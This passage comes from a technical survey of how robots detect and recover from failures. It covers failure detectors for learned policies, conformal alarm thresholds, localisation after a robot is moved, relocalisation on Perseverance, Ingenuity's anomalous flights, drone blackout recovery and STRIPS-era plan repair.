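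Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. The longer journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection in the non-overlapping case is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is enormous, and learnability in this sense does not mean a realistic amount of data is enough. The paper also has positive results, such as for images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

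In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider this theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability from a weaker, non-uniform kind and show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker kind.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some failures and raise false alarms, because a robot can drop a familiar cup in a familiar kitchen and can also succeed at something new. *SAFE* (2025), a paper about a failure detector of the same name, gives a success rate of 30% to 60% for vision-language-action models on tasks they have not trained on. Stopping the robot at every new task would prevent those successes.

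### Is the task progressing?

A program can check directly whether a task is going to plan. For the carried cup, it might require that, in every camera frame, the fingers are at least three centimetres apart, the cup is within five centimetres of the gripper, and the cup tilts by less than 15 degrees. A person can write these conditions, or a language model can generate them from the instruction. If one fails, the program identifies which one, and a planner can use that information to choose a response. The grasp monitor that Wang and colleagues tested takes a similar but simple approach, applying rules to the gripper's effort and closure.

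Checks written as code are fast and easy to inspect. They run into the qualification problem again, because they cover only the conditions that a person or model listed. They also need measurements. A program can't enforce a limit on tilt if the vision system can't find the cup, and it may raise a false alarm if the vision system finds the wrong one.

A robot can detect failures with a *vision-language model*, a neural network that answers questions about images. The robot sends the model recent camera frames and asks whether the task is proceeding normally. Because the model has learned what a spill or an empty hand generally looks like, it can recognise failures that nobody described for that particular task. But *FailureSpot* (2026), which presents a detector for vision-language-action models, points out that querying a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. Querying it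 less often reduces the computation but delays alarms.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a vision-language judge with a check on the consistency of the robot's actions. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Many policies predict a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so successive predictions overlap. If the overlapping parts disagree strongly, the policy is behaving erratically. In one test, a robot closed ordinary boxes in 91% of trials but boxes of an unfamiliar size in only 41%. The consistency check caught 99% of the erratic failures.

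This check can't catch a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that moves an empty hand smoothly towards the table. The judge is meant to catch those failures. But combining the detectors also combines their false alarms, so if each flags 5% of successful runs, the pair can flag up to 10%. In the box test, the consistency check had already caught nearly all the failures, so the judge mainly needed to avoid adding false alarms. The judges in that test were general-purpose models from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

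### Do the policy's own features predict failure?

A policy computes features of the scene to choose its actions, and a detector can reuse those features with almost no extra computation. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a detector that trains only on successful runs. Failures are hard to collect and too varied for anyone to gather a complete set. Even in the simple task of putting a square on a peg, one policy dropped the square early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up, and left it tilted in several ways.

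To compute FAIL-Detect's most successful score, a network first learns to convert observations from successful runs (camera features and the robot's joint positions) into noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. During a new run, the network converts each observation, and the detector measures how far the result is from the centre of that distribution. A large distance means that the robot is in a situation unlike those in successful runs. The method therefore also tests for unfamiliarity, but relative to successful runs.

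Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the best score in each setting, so a designer who had to choose one score beforehand should expect somewhat less. The two-step score took about 0.04 seconds per check, compared with 1.45 seconds for a consistency check that sampled 256 predictions. The consistency check usually raised its alarm after an average successful run would have finished, too late to be useful. The learned scores sometimes relied on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

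*SAFE* takes failed runs into account as well. Its developers plotted the internal features of a vision-language-action model during many tasks and found that failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call a "failure zone". In one example, the features entered the zone when the robot dropped a pot. If failure looks similar across tasks, a detector can learn it on some tasks and recognise it on others. One version of the detector computes

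sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where eₜ is the model's feature vector at step t, g is a small network and σ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. The score can only rise, and it rises fastest while the features resemble those of failing runs. For training, people label each run only as a success or a failure, and nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

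The developers tested the failure detector in simulation on three vision-language-action models, keeping some tasks out of training. The AUC is the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

| Detector | What raises the score | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty | The policy gave a low probability to part of the action it chose | 0.56 | 0.62 |
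| Action consistency | Successive predictions disagree | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FAIL-Detect's two-step score, adapted | Features resemble past failures more than past successes | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features are closer to stored failures than to stored successes | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE* | A small network recognises features of failing runs | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The averages are not fully comparable, because token uncertainty applied to only two of the four benchmarks and action consistency to three. The nearest-neighbour method did almost as well as the trained detector on familiar tasks. Distance performed badly on photographs, but here the method had examples of failure to compare with, which probably explains much of the difference. The trained detector has a clearer advantage on new tasks, but an AUC of 0.78 means that it still scores a successful run as more likely to fail than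 a failed one in about one in five comparisons. Its developers tested only manipulation tasks and don't know whether a detector trained on one kind of robot would work on another.

Two papers from 2026 criticise or extend this approach. *FailureSpot* addresses a flaw in training on whole-run labels. If a robot works normally for 20 seconds and then drops the cup, such labels mark the first 20 seconds as failure too, which blurs the distinction the detector is supposed to learn. *FailureSpot* therefore trains and tests its detector on individual moments. *VLA-FAIL* combines two signals that take little compute. One is more accurate, and the other gives earlier warnings and is better at catching a policy that repeats an action endlessly or falls back on default movements. Each signal did well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across them, and it was among the three best methods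 on nearly every task. Both papers compare their own detectors with others, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

### Setting the threshold

A detector needs a threshold to turn its score into an alarm, and repeated checks make that threshold harder to choose because it has to control false alarms over the whole run. If a detector checks 200 times during a run, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt about 18% of successful runs.

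*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses past successes to set the threshold for an alarm. In a simple version, a designer collects 99 successful runs that played no part in training, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of those 99 values. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, whatever the shape of its distribution.

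FAIL-Detect and *SAFE* use a version in which the threshold changes over time:

thresholdₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time t, and hₜ is a margin. The method chooses the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. This threshold can be loose during a grasp and tight while the arm is waiting, whereas a fixed one would have to be loose enough for the most difficult moment during the whole task.

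The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers could satisfy it while missing nearly all failures. It also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new run with a calibration run would not change any probabilities. Agents in open environments need a detector because conditions change, and those changes break exchangeability.

In real-robot tests, Xu and colleagues calibrated thresholds under ordinary conditions, then crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. Most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these runs were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. In simulation, however, thresholds held up when the camera shifted by ten centimetres. Recalibrating on successful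 runs from the changed conditions helped, but a designer can't collect such runs for conditions that nobody has foreseen. The detector in *SAFE* has the same problem on new tasks because its threshold comes from familiar ones. Experiments measured its accuracy on new tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 episodes of a task and fails in 10 of them. Its detector catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes, which would be better than any of the results above. It then raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so

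share of alarms that are right = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

Most alarms can be false even when a conformal guarantee with α = 5% holds. The guarantee limits the share of successes that trigger an alarm, but a person answering an alarm wants to know the share of alarms that are real. To make half the alarms correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% without missing any more failures.

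The same detector looks much better in a laboratory. The real-robot data for *SAFE* contains 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, and with that balance 95% of the example detector's alarms would be right. The share would also be high for today's least reliable robots. In results that Qin and colleagues cite, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model controlling a simulated robot, completed 22% of trials on average across 42 tasks, more than the five trained robot policies in the comparison. With 78% of trials failing, about 98% of the alarms would be right. As robots improve, a smaller share of an unchanged detector's alarms will be right, because there are fewer failures to find and more successes to interrupt.

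Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot only pauses for a second look, 50 unnecessary pauses in 1,000 episodes may be acceptable for catching 9 failures. If each alarm summons a person, most calls will be unnecessary, and people may start to ignore them. An unnecessary recovery can also turn a success into a failure, so tests of recovery systems such as Backtrack have to count false alarms as well as rescues.

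Designers can also run a slower check on the episodes that a fast one flags. Suppose a vision-language judge examines the 58 or so flagged episodes, confirms 90% of the real failures and rejects 90% of the false alarms. About 8 correct alarms and 5 false ones remain, so 62% are correct, and the robot uses the slower model in only 6% of episodes. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If a reflection on a wet counter causes both to err, the judge will confirm the false alarm.

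### Failures that raise no alarm

Some failures trigger none of these detectors. The input looks familiar, the policy's confidence is high, every written condition holds, and the outcome check measures the wrong thing. This can happen when a robot has lost its position and its surroundings match the wrong place on the map as well as the right one.

Dietterich describes how a near miss can go undetected. Suppose a self-driving car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If it passes one at a distance of one metre, its software can measure the violation and log a near miss. But if the pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so that the car passes more than two metres from them, its software detects no problem, even though the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had not moved.

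To detect this near miss, the car has to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped. It could extend the pedestrian's path from before the jump at the same speed and check whether the car's actual path would have come within two metres of it. Deciding which reactions count is difficult, because pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers adjust to one another all the time, and someone who waits at the kerb for a car to pass has not had a narrow escape. A detector that flagged every such adjustment would produce so many false alarms that the few dangerous cases would be hard to find. Dietterich lists counterfactual hazards like this one among the subjects that still need research.

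## Recovering a vision system

After a detector raises an alarm, a robot usually picks its next action from camera images and an estimate of its own position. If either is wrong, the action probably will be too. A wheeled robot that has lost its position can often stop and work out where it is, but a drone that loses its view in flight may have to manoeuvre before it can see again.

### Lost position

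Suppose a delivery robot is tracking its position on a map of an office building, and someone carries it to another corridor. This is the *kidnapped-robot problem*, which *Particle Filters in Robotics (Invited Talk)* (2013) calls the most difficult variant of localisation. The robot's software starts with a precise but wrong estimate, whereas after a normal start-up it can treat every position as possible. The same problem can arise if the robot leaves a lift on the wrong floor.

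Many robots track their position with *Monte Carlo localisation* (MCL). The software keeps many guesses, called particles, each a possible position and heading. At every update, it moves the particles by the distance the robot has travelled and weights each one by how well it matches the latest sensor readings. It then draws a new set, copying particles with high weights more often. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this removes poor guesses and concentrates particles near the true position.

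Plain MCL can't recover from a kidnapping once its particles have all gathered in one place. *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with LIDAR using Path Planning* (2022) points out that none of them is then near the robot's new position, and copying them can't create one that is. The software also hides the problem by rescaling the particles' weights to add up to 1, so the least bad of 1,000 wrong guesses can look like a good one.

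*Augmented* MCL looks at the weights before rescaling. Let w be the average likelihood of the current readings over all particles. The software keeps two running averages of w, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast:

w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow (w − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast (w − w_fast)

where α_slow is much smaller than α_fast. When it draws the new set, it replaces each particle by a random position on the map with probability

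p = max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

Take 1,000 particles, α_slow = 0.01 and α_fast = 0.2, with both averages at 0.50. Someone moves the robot, and w falls to 0.05. Then

w_slow = 0.50 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 0.50) = 0.4955

w_fast = 0.50 + 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.50) = 0.41

p = 1 − 0.41 / 0.4955 ≈ 0.17

About 170 of the new particles are random and the other 830 are copies. If the next readings fit just as badly, p rises to 0.31. Once a random particle lands near the robot's true position, it fits the readings far better than the others and soon has many copies. The fast average then rises back above the slow one, and p returns to zero.

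A fixed threshold on w would be harder to set, because readings may fit the map less well in a cluttered office than in a bare corridor even when the position is right. The slow average provides a recent normal level for comparison, but it also adjusts to low values of w while the robot is lost. If w stayed at 0.05 in the example, the share of random particles would peak at about 87% and then decline to about 6% after 500 updates, even though the robot would be no closer to knowing its position. W may not fall at all if the new corridor looks just like the old one.

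Random guesses also work much better in small spaces. *Deep Samplable Observation Model for Global Localization and Kidnapping* (2020) notes that if there are few particles, none may fall near the true position. In a room of 10 by 10 metres, with the heading known from a compass, the chance that at least one of 170 random particles lands within half a metre of the robot is about 74%. On an office floor of 2,000 square metres, where a useful guess must also have the heading right to within 15 degrees, it is about 0.6%. The paper addresses this by using the current laser scan to choose where to place new particles.

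A person walking past the sensors can also lower w and trigger a recovery the robot doesn't need. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) addresses this problem on a small drone with a compass heading and four sensors that each measure a single distance. The software discards any distance that doesn't fit the map before it weights the particles, and it caps p. In simulated rooms, its average position error was about 5 centimetres, whereas plain MCL's error reached 12.3 centimetres when obstacles moved. In real flights, in a space of only about 2.1 by 1.6 metres, average errors were 6.4 to 7.7 centimetres.

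But the filter can hinder recovery. When the drone's estimated position is far off, all four distances may disagree with the map at that position. The software then discards them all, leaves both averages unchanged and adds no random particles. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar say this was rare in their experiments, and suggest readmitting the distances after several updates have used none.

### Finding the position from images

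A camera image contains much more information than four distances, and sometimes one picture is enough to identify a place. *Visual relocalisation* usually takes three steps:

1. **Image retrieval.** The software turns the current image into a short numerical code and looks for stored images of mapped places with similar codes.
2. **Matching.** It finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a window frame, that appear both in the current image and in the retrieved ones.
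3. **Pose estimation.** The map holds the three-dimensional position of each matched point. The software works out where the camera must be, and which way it must face, for those points to appear where they do.

For the last step, write Xᵢ for the position of point i in the map and uᵢ for its place in the image. The software looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − π(RXᵢ + t)‖²

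where π is the rule by which the camera projects a point in space onto its image. Some of the matches will be wrong, and a few bad ones can ruin the answer. The usual defence is to compute candidate poses from three matches picked at random, count how many of the other matches agree, and repeat. If half the matches are right, the chance that all three picks are right is one in eight, so 35 tries have a 99% chance of including at least one good set.

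Relocalisation needs a stored image to match, and a robot that has entered a new part of the building has none. When ORB-SLAM3, an open-source mapping program from 2021, loses track of the robot's position, it first tries to relocalise in the maps it already has. If that fails for several seconds, it begins a new map from the current position. When the robot later returns to a place in an old map, the program recognises it, calculates how the two maps line up and merges them. Until then, the robot can keep moving without knowing where it is on the old map, but it can't plan a route to anything there. A mistaken merger would turn two similar corridors into one, so the program requires agreement across several images before it merges maps.

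NASA's Perseverance rover has used relocalisation on Mars since February 2026. JPL, which operates the rover, explains in *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) that Perseverance tracks its movement by comparing camera images taken every few feet. Small errors add up, and after a long drive the estimated position can be wrong by up to 35 metres. The rover may then stop early because it could be close to dangerous ground. People on Earth used to match its panorama with pictures from orbit and send back its position, which could take a day or more.

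The rover now does this matching itself in about two minutes, and finds its position to within about 25 centimetres. Nash, Dwight and colleagues (2024) describe the method, which compares images by a modified census transform. A standard census transform records which pixels are brighter than their neighbours, so a change in overall brightness has little effect. Biesiadecki and Romano (2026) write that the result lets the rover reset its position uncertainty to nearly zero. In tests on panoramas from 264 earlier stops, the software found the right place every time. If later stops resemble the earlier ones, this rules out a failure rate above about 1.1% with 95% confidence.

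Perseverance's recovery system runs on a fast smartphone-era processor that the rover previously used to communicate with a helicopter. Engineers made the processor repeat each calculation, and one of the rover's main computers checks that the answers agree. During testing, the calculated position was repeatedly off by one millimetre, and the team traced the error to about 25 damaged bits in a gigabyte of memory. The software now avoids those bits.

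### Choosing a manoeuvre

Perseverance can work out its position while parked, but a drone flying between trees may have a second or less to respond to a bad image. Two papers by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked at how a drone could learn to do this. *Introspective Perception* (2016) used a small drone to fly through dense forest. The drone tracked its movement with a downward-facing camera and sent images from a forward-facing camera to a computer on the ground, which sent back a path. The researchers trained a separate model to predict when the vision system would fail, so the drone did not have to rely on that system's own confidence.

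After a warning, the drone still has to choose a response. In *Learning robust failure response for autonomous vision based flight*, Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017) described a system that learned from experience which simple manoeuvre was most likely to help after each failure. They reported that the learned manoeuvres helped a real quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to recover. The right manoeuvre depends on the cause of the failure. For example, turning away may help if the sun is shining into the lens, but it won't help if the camera has stopped working.

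Learning from experience requires failures to learn from, and these are expensive if each one may end in a tree. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *Fare*, avoided this with a system, later renamed InFeR, that trains only on successful driving. It modifies a navigation policy that has learned to imitate a person, in this case from 30 hours of remote-controlled driving along paths. During training, the network has to squeeze each image into a small set of features that are just enough to predict the person's action. A penalty also keeps those features close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. For a new image, with μⱼ and σⱼ² as the mean and variance of feature j, the measure of unfamiliarity is

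score = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A feature with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the score. One with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5.

InFeR then traces the score back through the network to find which parts of the image raised it. This shows where the unfamiliar thing is, but not what it is. The software divides the image into left, middle and right. If the unfamiliar region is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise, it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If several attempts don't bring it back to familiar input, it stops and calls for help.

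Wang, Loo and Hsu tested the system on a four-legged robot, with 10 trials for each kind of failure. To find out whether the location of the unfamiliar region mattered, they also tested a version that chose its manoeuvres at random.

| Failure | What counted as success | InFeR | Random manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Calling for help | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dead-end path | Calling for help | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
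| Blockage the robot can get around | Resuming the route | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Person or object suddenly close | Getting clear and resuming | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The perfect scores are for failures the robot could not fix, so "success" there means it correctly gave up. Where recovery was possible, InFeR succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and random manoeuvres in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The times are a little more informative. InFeR took 6.7 seconds to get around a blockage, versus 10.4 for random manoeuvres, but it was no faster with sudden obstacles. With a second navigation policy, which steers towards a goal image, the system handled 7 of 10 sudden obstacles.

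InFeR also completed a 300-metre route from an indoor plaza through a park, recovering from several failures, including one at a type of railing that was not in its training data. In some of the failed trials, the software marked the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the blockage it had just left. The robot does not store which turns it has tried, and Wang, Loo and Hsu suggest adding a memory of them.

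### Moving to see again

When an agent loses its view, the best response can depend on a cause it has no way of knowing at the time. Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, simulated a drone that flew slowly around a circle with a one-metre radius. In some flights its cameras went dark for eight seconds. In others they went dark whenever the drone was inside a certain 1.35-metre stretch of the route. The drone should wait in the first case and move in the second, but the two look exactly the same at the start.

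The recovery module moves the drone to test whether its location is causing the darkness. After 0.15 seconds without a usable image, the module treats the view as lost, and the drone brakes and backs up about half a metre along the path it came by. If the view returns, the location is probably causing the darkness, and the drone then flies through the dark area without stopping. If the view doesn't return, the drone hovers for about six seconds and, if it is still blind, continues along its route. Optionally, the drone also uses ORB-SLAM3 to relocalise in a map from before the blackout. All rows below use the same flight controller and show completed flights out of 96.

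| Response | Dark for eight seconds | Dark stretch of route |
|---|---|---|
| Keep flying to schedule | 70 | 69 |
| Hover and wait | 93 | 0 |
| Back up, wait, then continue | 92 | 70 |
| The same, with relocalisation | 93 | 85 |

Backing up scored hardly any better than flying straight through on the dark stretch. Its advantage is that the same routine works in both conditions. Most of the further gain comes from relocalisation.

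The detailed flight records show why. While the cameras are dark, the drone estimates its movement from an *inertial measurement unit* (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

½at²

after t seconds. The simulated drone's estimate was off by about 8 centimetres after 4 seconds, which corresponds to an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity. The formula then gives 25 centimetres after 7 seconds, and the measured drift was 25 to 30. After a minute it would be 18 metres. Braking and backing up did not slow this drift. They helped because the drone saw ground it had seen before when its view returned, and it could then correct nearly all the error, leaving only 2% to 8%. A drone that came out on the far side of the dark stretch saw new ground, and sometimes locked on to it with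 its position still wrong.

Relocalisation helped most in those cases. Of 20 flights with a bad exit, only 4 counted as completions using the drone's uncorrected position estimate, compared with 18 using the corrected one. But the map has small errors too. In recorded flights of real drones, correcting from the map increased the average error from 9 to 16 centimetres after one-second blackouts and reduced it slightly after four-second ones. An agent should therefore relocalise only if its position estimate has probably drifted by more than the map's error.

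Zhang and Jiao chose their main comparisons before running the flights, which makes the results more trustworthy, but the test conditions favoured this routine. The simulated airspace had no obstacles for a drone to hit while reversing blind. At 0.19 metres per second, the drone needed only about 20 centimetres to stop, so backing up half a metre was enough to leave the dark stretch. At 1.75 times that speed, the worst-case stopping distance would be the full half metre. The routine also delayed the drone by 9 to 14 seconds, which may not matter for an inspection but would matter in traffic.

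### Slowing down, cleaning and switching sensors

If the view is poor but not gone, an agent can slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see. By the stopping-distance formula, a car with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from about 19 metres per second. If fog cuts visibility from 40 metres to 20, the car has to slow to about 13 metres per second. Slowing down also sharpens the images. With an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a camera moves 10 centimetres during each picture at 10 metres per second, and half that at 5. However, slowing down won't help if the lens is dirty, and it creates danger in fast traffic.

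A dirty lens needs cleaning with a wiper or a jet of air or water, but the agent first has to establish that the dirt is on the lens and not in the scene. One clue is that a mud spot on the lens stays in the same part of the image while everything else moves past. If cleaning fails or the camera is broken, the agent can switch to another sensor, but only if the same cause hasn't affected both. Two cameras behind one muddy windscreen are likely to fail together, and fog can degrade a laser scanner as well as a camera. The replacement must also measure what the agent needs. For example, a downward-pointing laser can measure a drone's height but not its sideways speed.

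A robot that loses its vision has to estimate its motion from other sensors. A wheeled robot can count wheel turns, and if nothing else works, it can usually stop where it is. A flying robot has to keep controlling its motion until it lands, and without its camera it may have little more than an inertial measurement unit (IMU) to rely on.

### Two flights on Mars

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter faced this problem twice on Mars. NASA built it for up to five test flights, and it made 72 between 2021 and 2024. It navigated using an IMU and a ground-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software predicted where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures would appear, compared this with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position, speed and tilt.

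About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, a glitch lost a single image. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, written by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, every later image arrived intact but with the wrong timestamp. If the shift was one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, a helicopter flying at 4 metres per second would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time. Because of the wrong timestamps, the software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, until it came in to land. NASA does not say what caused the glitch, and *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) offers only a plausible scenario, reconstructed from public documents.

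Ingenuity nevertheless landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. Grip gives two main reasons. Engineers had designed the control system with a large stability margin, so it could tolerate considerable errors, including timing errors, without losing control. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore its camera in the last part of every descent, to keep its motion estimates smooth. Once it did so on flight 6, the swinging stopped and it touched down at its normal speed. The helicopter recovered without having to diagnose the fault. A detector that looked for unfamiliar images would probably have missed the fault, because each picture showed ordinary Martian ground.

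Flight 72, in January 2024, was a short vertical hop to 12 metres. By then Ingenuity had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few rocks. On flight 70, four weeks earlier, it had crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground in its mission, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The navigation system needed textured ground, and its designers had expected flat terrain covered with pebbles.

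JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline. Ingenuity began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. In the scenario investigators consider most likely, errors in the navigation system's estimates caused the helicopter to land with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and tip, and the sudden movement broke all four rotor blades. Grip said at a briefing on the findings, reported by SpaceNews, that steep slopes may also have contributed to the navigation problem. The investigators had no eyewitness or flight recorder, and they say other scenarios also fit the data.

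On flight 6, Ingenuity went without its camera only in the final moments before touchdown. On flight 72, the software lost most of its visual information about sideways speed early in the descent, and no stability margin could replace it. Hovering would not have helped, because the sand would have looked the same a minute later. Flying on to rockier ground might have worked, but the helicopter would have had to cross the sand using the failing speed estimate. A safer time to act was before take-off, when flight planners could compare the terrain with what the navigation system needed.

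## Recovering from a failed plan

A robot's plan can stop working even when the robot sees clearly and knows its position. A plan is a sequence of actions that a program chooses in advance because, according to its model of the world, they lead to the goal. If the model lists a door as open but the door is closed, the robot has to work out how much of the plan it can still use.

### Finding the step to resume from

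Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute studied this problem around 1970 with Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans, describing each action by its preconditions (facts that must be true beforehand) and the facts it adds to or deletes from the robot's model of the world. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson wrote that many problems of execution would disappear if the robot made a whole new plan after every step, but that this would take too much computation. PLANEX instead kept track of what the remaining steps depended on.

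The facts needed before step i form a kernel, Kᵢ. For a plan of n steps, as Fikes (1971) explains in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, PLANEX computes the kernels backwards from the goal:

Kₙ₊₁ = the facts that the goal requires

Kᵢ = the preconditions of step i, plus every fact in Kᵢ₊₁ that step i does not add

If kernel Kᵢ is true and the actions work as described, steps i to n will reach the goal. Suppose Shakey is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has two steps and three kernels.

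| Kernel | Facts that must hold | What to do if this is the latest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| K₃ | The box is in room 1 | Stop, because the task is done |
| K₂ | The robot and the box are in room 2, and a door connects the rooms | Push the box through the door |
| K₁ | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and a door connects the rooms | Go through the door |

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and resumes at the first true one it finds. If Shakey fails to get through the door, K₁ is still true and the robot tries again. If someone has already moved the box into room 1, K₃ is true and the robot skips both steps. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan. Checking a fact was slow on the computers of the time, and many facts belong to several kernels, so PLANEX stores the facts in a *triangle table* that lets it check each one only once. Each row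 holds the preconditions of one step, each column holds the facts that one step added, and each kernel is a rectangle within the table.

Fikes illustrates the method with an imagined run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. The robot's model has three mistakes: box 1 is in the wrong place, another box is missing, and a closed door is marked as open. On the way to box 1, the robot bumps into the missing box, backs up, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. The first kernel is still the latest true one, so PLANEX retries the step with a route around the obstacle. Box 1 isn't where the model has it, and another picture shows that it is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. When Shakey then reaches the closed door, no kernel is true. STRIPS takes each kernel as a possible goal and finds a route through a third room that brings the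 robot and box 3 to the starting point of the original plan's last step.

PLANEX checks the kernels against the model, so it can't react to a change the robot's sensors have missed. The 1971 algorithm also doesn't limit how many times it can repeat an action. Shakey's second attempt to reach box 1 differed from the first only because the collision had added an obstacle to the model. If the wheels had slipped and the model had stayed the same, PLANEX would have ordered the same action indefinitely.

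By 1972 PLANEX could also change the objects in a plan. STRIPS replaced specific names with variables where it could, so "go through door 2" became "go through a door that leads to the target room". If one door was locked, the robot might reuse the same steps with a different door. Both this generalisation and the backwards calculation are still in use. A blog post with the same title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, promotes an AAAI 2026 paper that uses them to learn planning rules. According to the post, these rules beat the best existing methods.

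### Replanning and plan repair

When a plan fails, the agent can make a new one from its current state (*replanning*) or change the old one as little as possible (*plan repair*). Repair seems like it should be quicker because most of the planning is already done.

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, found that repairing an old plan can't be guaranteed to take less computation than making a new one. In the simple planning language they analysed, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no fast method is known. Deciding whether there is a plan that keeps at least k steps of the old one is also PSPACE-complete. For some restricted kinds of problem, repair is harder than planning. A computer can make a new plan quickly, but finding one that keeps as many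 old steps as possible is NP-complete, so no fast method is known, even when the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact.

Having to keep as many of the old steps as possible makes repairing a plan difficult. A planner can normally stop at any plan that works, but a program that must maximize reuse may have to compare many subsets of the old steps, and a 20-step plan has about a million. Nebel and Koehler concluded that maximum reuse makes sense only if abandoning a planned step has undesirable consequences.

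When an agent shares its work with others, changing its plan often disrupts theirs. If a hospital robot changes the order of its deliveries, nurses may be waiting in the wrong places. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) defines stability as how closely a new plan resembles the old one. One simple way to measure the difference is to count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. The paper's repair program adapted the old plan with LPG, an existing planner that makes local changes to a flawed plan. In the experiments, it produced more stable plans than replanning did and could produce them faster.

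These experiments are consistent with the theory, because Nebel and Koehler's result concerns the hardest cases and the largest possible reuse, while a program like that of Fox and colleagues keeps whatever parts of the old plan it can easily use. In *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, Saetti and Scala (2022) presented a method that guarantees the closest possible plan. They translate the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem whose optimal solution is the plan closest to the old one. In many of their test cases, this also worked better than replanning from scratch, even though it must meet the requirement that makes repair hard in theory, keeping as much of the old plan as possible. More recently, *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) compared ways of repairing hierarchical plans, which break large tasks into smaller ones.

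A robot that works alone has less reason to keep its plan stable. Replanning may suit it better, because a repaired plan can keep a detour that is no longer necessary. The computing time that deterred Shakey's designers has also fallen. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for robot software that replans after every step, in less than a millisecond each time. Its planner only applies fixed rules to short tasks, though, and a planner that calls a large language model takes much longer.

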